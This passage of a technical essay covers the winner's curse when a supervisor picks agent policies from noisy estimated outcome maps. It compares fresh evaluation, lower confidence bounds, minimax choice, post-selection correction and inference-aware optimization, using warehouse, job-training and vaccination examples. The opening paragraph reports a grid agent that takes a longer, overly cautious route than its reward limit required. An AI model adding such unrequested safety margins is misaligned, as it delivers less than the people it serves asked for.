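An agent can add a margin that nobody asked for. Ávila Pires and colleagues told an agent on a grid to finish quickly while keeping its total reward above −7. The quickest route takes three steps and gives a total reward of about −6, which is within the limit. The agent averaged 3.4 steps when the penalty for breaking the limit had a weight of 50, and 6.0 steps when the weight was 500. The change should have made little difference to an agent with accurate estimates. The researchers think that small errors in the estimated risk, multiplied by the large penalty, made the agent too cautious.

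If the agent reaches an interior target by mixing policies, the average can also hide unacceptable outcomes. Reymond and colleagues give the example of a hydroelectric plant whose managers would refuse any policy that might drain the reservoir completely, however good its average outcome. Choosing a target well inside the front does not avoid this problem if the mixture includes a dangerous policy.

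Margins based on noise alone fail when systematic error shifts the whole map. If every corner of the simplex is too high by the same vector $s$, every mixture, including the centre, is also too high by $s$, because the probabilities sum to one. In the warehouse, if every estimated total is 3 units too high, a target set with the margin of 8.9 is attainable on only about 52% of maps instead of 95%.

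A supervisor can also undo the benefit by searching for the most attractive interior point. Suppose they will accept only an even mixture of two of the twenty warehouse policies. The expected overestimate is zero if they name the two before seeing the map. But if they choose the best-looking of all 190 pairs, they get the two policies with the highest estimates, and the expected overestimate is 5.2 units, only slightly below the 5.9 for the single best-looking policy. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of the twenty has the same expected overestimate as that mixture, because it picks one of the same two policies at random.

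The supervisor can prevent this by fixing the reference policies and the fraction $r$ before looking at the estimates. But if they commit to a target in advance, they can no longer use the map to work out what they want, which was one of the main reasons for showing it to them.

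## When do fresh evaluation and cautious selection work?

Fresh evaluation works when the new runs resemble real use and the supervisor doesn't then choose among many new results. Cautious selection, which lowers the estimates for poorly measured policies before choosing, gives a value that the chosen policy will probably reach, though its true value is often much higher. Both let the supervisor study the estimated outcomes before deciding what they want, unlike a target fixed in advance.

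### Running the policies again

In a fresh evaluation, the agent runs the listed policies again and the supervisor sees only the new results. The errors in these results are independent of the errors in the map, so if the supervisor has already chosen a policy, the new estimate for that policy is unbiased.

If the supervisor uses the new results to choose again, the bias returns, but it is smaller. Suppose each warehouse estimate came from one simulated day, or episode, so a day's total has a standard deviation of 3.16. Averaging 100 days reduces the standard error to 0.316. With five equally good finalists, the highest new total is too high by an average of 1.16 standard errors, or 0.37 units. The table compares three ways to allocate the same 500 days.

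| Use of 500 new days | Standard error of each total | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Run the map's favourite for 500 days | 0.14 | 0 |
| Run five finalists for 100 days each and pick the highest | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Run all twenty for 25 days each and pick the highest | 0.63 | 1.18 |

The method in the top row has no bias, but it gives the supervisor no chance to find a better policy. That doesn't matter in this warehouse, where all twenty policies are equally good, but it could matter a lot where some are better than others. Running the winning finalist again would remove the remaining bias of 0.37.

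The new averages have to exclude the old results. If the map had also used 100 days per policy, the five highest of its twenty estimates would be too high by 1.21 standard errors on average. Averaging the old and new results would leave half of that error, even before the supervisor chose again.

Setting data aside for evaluation can lead to a worse choice. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) measured this in simulations based on JOBSTART, a 1980s US experiment that offered job training to high-school dropouts at 13 sites. When they chose the best site from half the data and evaluated it on the other half, the chosen site's true effect was on average $514 (more than 26%) lower than when they chose from all the data.

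Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. *Valuing Winners* simulated experiments with two treatments and found that cross-fitting gave the least biased value for the winner when the treatments were equal or moderately different. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected estimate did better. Choosing the treatment with the highest average across all the data lost the least value to wrong choices. The paper also warns that a correction can add so much variance that a manager can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing option.

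### Spending a limited number of runs

More runs per policy reduce the noise, but they leave fewer runs for trying other policies. Ondes and Hunter work out the balance for a simple search that spreads its trial policies evenly over the available settings and runs each equally often. With a budget of $b$ runs, $q$ adjustable settings and normal noise, the number of policies to try is about

$$m=\left(\frac{4b}{3\ln b}\right)^{q/(q+2)}.$$

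For 10,000 simulated days and two settings, such as the robots' speed and their distance from people, the rule is to simulate 38 policies for 263 days each. With four settings, it is 127 policies for 78 days each. Halving the error takes slightly more than 16 times as many simulated days with two settings and 64 times as many with four. Adding objectives has a much smaller effect, because the number of days needed grows only a little faster than the logarithm of the number of objectives.

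A search can also use information from similar policies. Huang and Zabinsky (2025), in *Non-linear Multi-objective Optimization with Probabilistic Branch and Bound*, run each policy once and average its result with those of its neighbours. They found that running every policy repeatedly took far more computation. Averaging adds systematic error because the neighbours' true values differ, but the method reduces this error by shrinking the neighbourhood as results accumulate.

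Adaptive resampling saves runs by repeating only those that could change the front. Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn (2025), in *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems*, decide after each round of a search whether a candidate deserves another run:

1. They draw random samples from the candidate's own results to see how much its average could vary. If it has had only one run, they borrow errors from recently repeated candidates.
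2. From 100 such averages, they estimate the probability that the candidate dominates each member of the current front.
3. They run it again only if the highest of these probabilities lies between two thresholds, such as 0.1 and 0.9. Below the lower one the candidate looks hopeless, and above the upper one another run would probably change nothing.

In simulations with 50,000 runs per search, this method did significantly better than Fieldsend and Everson's rolling tide algorithm in 64.7% of cases and significantly worse in 24.7%. Compared with using a fixed number of runs per candidate, it did better in 20.7% of cases and worse in 22.4%. The fixed approach did well when the noise was skewed so that no result could look much better than the truth. Repeating runs then helped the search little, even when the noise was large. With normal noise, the fixed approach came first in 280 of 1,980 comparisons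 and adaptive resampling in 549.

Budszuhn and colleagues scored the policies they found by their true values, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the displayed estimates were. The upper threshold could preserve a lucky estimate, because a candidate gets no further runs once it looks certain to belong on the front. A supervisor would still need a separate evaluation after the search.

### Choosing the highest lower bound

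Cautious selection can start from a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a multiple $k$ of its standard error. The supervisor might pick any policy, so the bounds have to hold for all policies at once. With 20 policies and two objectives, there are 40 bounds, and they all hold at least 95% of the time if each has at most a 0.05/40 chance of being too high. For normal errors, this gives $k=3.02$.

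On the original warehouse map, the bounds are 3.0 units below the estimates for throughput and 9.1 below for safety. Policy 7, estimated at (7.8, 18.1), has bounds of (4.8, 9.0), and its true value is (7, 14). On at least 95% of maps, no true value falls below its bound, whichever policy the supervisor picks. This holds even if they choose their weights while looking at the map, as long as no weight is negative.

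With this freedom, the bounds for the two objectives add up to a total 12.1 units below the estimate. If the supervisor instead fixes equal weights beforehand, the map needs only 20 bounds on the total, with $k=2.81$, and each lies 8.9 below its estimate. Even this smaller margin can block real improvements. If the new policies were truly worth 26 and the human crew 24, the best lower bound would exceed 24 on only about a quarter of maps. With 100 days per policy, the margin would fall to 0.9 and the supervisor would almost always switch.

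Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, propose choosing the policy with the highest lower bound. This can differ from the policy with the highest estimate only when some estimates are noisier than others. In the earlier example, the noisy policy is estimated at 10 with a standard error of 4, and the precise one at 8 with a standard error of 1. With two policies, $k$ is 1.96, and subtracting $k$ standard errors from each estimate gives lower bounds of 2.2 and 6.0. The supervisor therefore picks the precise policy, as with shrinkage, but doesn't need a prior.

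A short argument limits the loss from a wrong choice. Let $b$ be the truly best policy, $c$ the chosen one, $V$ a true value, $\hat V$ an estimate and $s$ a standard error. Then

$$V_c\;\ge\;\hat V_c-ks_c\;\ge\;\hat V_b-ks_b\;\ge\;V_b-(k+z)s_b.$$

The first step holds whenever the bounds hold, the second holds because $c$ has the highest bound, and the third assumes that the best policy's estimate is at most $z$ standard errors too low. The loss is therefore at most $(k+z)s_b$, however noisy the other estimates are. This limit is weak when the best policy is poorly measured, as a new and unusual policy may well be. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

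They apply the rule to 14 US social programmes, comparing them by benefits per dollar of net government spending. They split the programmes into two groups by the age of the people served. Choosing the highest estimate would give the whole budget to one programme, but in both groups the rule spreads the money over several, because the estimated benefit of a mixture is more precise.

### Preparing for the worst plausible map

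A supervisor can also work with a set of maps that fit the evidence. Under a maximin rule, the supervisor finds each policy's lowest value across these maps and chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound is the special case in which the set contains every map consistent with the bounds.

The set can also cover doubts that don't come from noise. Suppose one simulator assumes that workers keep to the marked paths and another lets them step off. Policy A is worth 10 in the first and 4 in the second, while B is worth 7 and 6. Maximin chooses B because its worst value is 6, while A's is 4.

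Under minimax regret, the supervisor instead minimizes the most they could lose by not having chosen the best policy. A does 2 units worse than B if the workers step off the paths, and B does 3 units worse than A if they keep to them, so the supervisor chooses A. The supervisor can apply these rules without probabilities for the two simulators, but has to decide which kind of bad outcome matters more, and the set has to include a map close to the truth.

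*Producing Policy Recommendations*, a 2026 overview, reports that a decision maker choosing among rules that limit regret with high probability loses essentially nothing by considering only those based on confidence sets.

Offline reinforcement learning uses similar caution during training. The agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, so it can't try an action and discover that its estimate was too high. A pessimistic version of Q-learning lowers the estimate for each action in proportion to its standard error $\sigma(s',a')$ before taking the maximum:

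$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')-k\,\sigma(s',a')\big].$$

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't need explicit standard errors. Its training penalty lowers the values of actions the agent would favour and raises those of recorded actions. Both methods keep the agent closer to behaviour it has evidence for.

Pessimism can make the values on a map much too low. In the earlier model with ten equally good actions in every situation and a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary Q-learning overestimates by about 15 standard deviations. If $k$ is 2.58, enough to cover all ten actions at once, the pessimistic estimate is about 10 standard deviations too low. The agent may still behave well, but a supervisor who compares its estimated value with that of an ordinary agent could wrongly reject it. Running both agents again would put their values on the same scale.

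### Correcting the value after the choice

Inference after selection corrects the estimated value of the chosen policy without changing the choice. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval assumes someone chose the option before seeing the data. For the warehouse policy with the highest estimated value of the twenty, an ordinary 95% interval contains the true value only about 60% of the time.

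Andrews and colleagues use the runner-up's estimate. A policy wins only if its estimate is above all the others, so among the maps on which it wins, its estimate follows a normal curve cut off at the runner-up's. The corrected value $\mu$ is the one for which the observed estimate $x$ would be the median of that curve. If the runner-up's estimate is $y$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

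$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)=\frac12\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The table applies this to policy 7, whose estimated total was 25.9 and whose true total is 21.

| Runner-up's estimated total | Corrected total for policy 7 |
|---|---|
| 20.9 | 25.6 |
| 23.9 | 23.5 |
| 24.9 | 19.7 |

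The correction is close to zero when the chosen policy's estimate is far above the runner-up's. It is large when the two estimates are close, because a narrow win is what the supervisor would expect if the policy's true value were low and it had won by luck. The corrected value is equally likely to be too high or too low, but after a narrow win it can be very imprecise, with an extremely wide confidence interval.

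The researchers' hybrid method limits the width by combining this correction with an interval that holds for all options at once. They tested both methods on neighbourhoods in 50 US commuting zones, picking those where children from low-income families seemed to reach the highest incomes as adults. They measured gains in percentiles of the income distribution, relative to the neighbourhoods where families with housing vouchers already lived.

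| Method | Average estimated gain | Average width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Correction from the runner-up alone | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The corrections lower the estimates, but the chosen neighbourhoods still look substantially better. In simulations based on the same data, intervals from empirical Bayes shrinkage contained the true value as rarely as 1% of the time in some zones. They did worst on average where a normal prior fitted badly.

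The "zoom correction" in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) needs only a limit on how often errors of each size occur, and doesn't assume that they are normal or independent. The more options are close enough to compete with the winner, the wider the winner's confidence interval. If errors are normal, a 95% interval extends 3.02 standard errors on each side with twenty close competitors, and the usual 1.96 when one option is far ahead of the rest.

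In the simplest version, though, the lower end of the interval begins to shrink only when an option is about 12 standard errors behind the winner. The twenty warehouse estimates usually span fewer than four standard errors, so the supervisor would gain nothing there. The method also gives valid intervals for near-winners, which is useful if the supervisor looks at the map and prefers a policy that ranks second or third.

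Another option is to add random noise to the selection step. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) found that estimators of this kind had the lowest error when the true effects were close to zero. But Zrnic and Fithian point out that the noise makes the choice itself worse.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) adapts a correction to reinforcement learning policies that analysts evaluate using data collected under a different policy. The policies' estimated values are often highly correlated because they share the same data, and several policies may tie for best. The correction handles both problems for a finite list of policies.

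### Choosing a policy that can pass a test

A corrected value doesn't help much if the chosen policy turns out to be no better than the present one. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) choose a policy with its later evaluation in mind. They divide the policy's predicted improvement $\tau$ by the standard error $s$ that its estimate will have on held-out data. The ratio $\tau/s$ predicts how strong the evidence will be that the policy beats the present one. They then compute the Pareto front between $\tau/s$ and $\tau$.

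The test uses inverse probability weighting, so a policy that differs greatly from past practice has few matching cases in the data and a large standard error. Mixing the new policy with the old one doesn't help, because a half-and-half mixture halves both $\tau$ and $s$. The optimizer has to concentrate its changes where the predicted benefit is large compared with the noise. According to Bastani and colleagues, it therefore focuses on dropping bad treatments, which is easier than identifying the best one.

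They applied the method to an experiment that tested 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination on about 680,000 pharmacy customers. A model trained on part of the data predicted that choosing the message that looked best for each person would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the held-out data, the rate rose by 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. An inference-aware policy also achieved about 3.5%, but its standard error was small enough for the result to be significant at the 95% level. Another inference-aware policy achieved about half that improvement, with significance at the 99% level.

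The method therefore made the improvement easier to confirm, but not noticeably larger, and its predictions were still far too optimistic. Bastani and colleagues also seem to have chosen these two policies by their held-out results, which brings back some selection. To avoid this, a supervisor would have to choose a point on the front before seeing those results.

The researchers also simulated 33,782 refugees, using 24,327 to train a model and 9,455 to test the assignments. They ran three versions of the simulation, varying how much a person's chance of employment depended on the match between person and city. The model predicted large gains in all three.

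| How much the match matters | Assignment with the highest predicted employment | Inference-aware assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| A little | No significant gain | Significant at up to the 99% level |
| Moderately | Barely significant at the 95% level | Significant at the 99% level |

Where gains were possible, the inference-aware assignments did at least about as well as the others on average employment. Reassuringly, the method didn't produce a convincing improvement where no gain was possible. However, the test assumed that the researchers knew the probability of each past placement, which a real agency might have to estimate.

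### When the test is unsafe or unlike real use

Pinterest could try three policies on live users because a badly ordered home feed does little harm. A warehouse can't test dangerous robot policies around its workers this way. Even a test that seems safe may be too short to reveal rare accidents. A policy that caused an accident on 3% of days would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 days without one. Choosing the finalist with the fewest accidents would then partly favor luck.

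Conditions can also change between the test and real use. In JOBSTART, a centre in San Jose appeared to raise earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, far more than any other site. The US government tried to reproduce its programme at 12 new sites, where earnings fell by an estimated $1,135. The difference between the two studies was too large for selection and noise to explain. San Jose's lead was so large that Andrews and colleagues' corrections for the optimizer's curse changed its estimate by at most $3. They had to reconstruct the standard errors, but found that plausible mistakes in them were unlikely to change the conclusion. The centre had unusually close ties to local employers, which the new sites may not have been able to copy.

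Systematic error causes a similar failure when the new runs come from the same simulator, as with sample splitting. More runs reduce the margin between the estimates and the safety bounds but not the error, so the supervisor becomes more confident in a false value. Suppose the simulator overstates every policy's safety by 3 units. After one day per policy, the bounds are 9.1 units below the estimates and will usually hold. After 100 days, they are only 0.9 units below, and almost all will be too high.

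### What each remedy needs to know

The remedies depend on different kinds of knowledge, and a supervisor may have some of it and not the rest.

| Remedy | What the supervisor needs to know | Can it change the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | The noise in each estimate and how much true values vary between policies | Yes, especially if some estimates are noisier |
| Interior target | Which reference policies to mix, and what the agent does if it misses | Yes |
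| Fresh evaluation | How to run the policies safely in realistic conditions | Yes, if the supervisor chooses again |
| Highest lower bound | The standard errors, and a limit on the largest error among all policies | Yes, if some estimates are noisier |
| Minimax choice | A set of maps that includes one close to the truth | Yes |
| Correction after selection | How large the errors can be and, for some methods, how the supervisor chose | No |
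| Inference-aware optimization | How past data assigned treatments, and a model of their effects and noise | Yes |

The supervisor can combine several of these methods, for example by using lower bounds or shrinkage to pick five finalists from the map and then running each for 100 new days. Simultaneous 95% lower bounds for the five finalists would be 0.26 units below the new estimates for throughput and 0.77 below for safety, compared with 3.0 and 9.1 on the original map. If the supervisor suspects that the simulator is wrong, some of those 500 days would be better spent in a supervised warehouse trial with few robots and low speeds.
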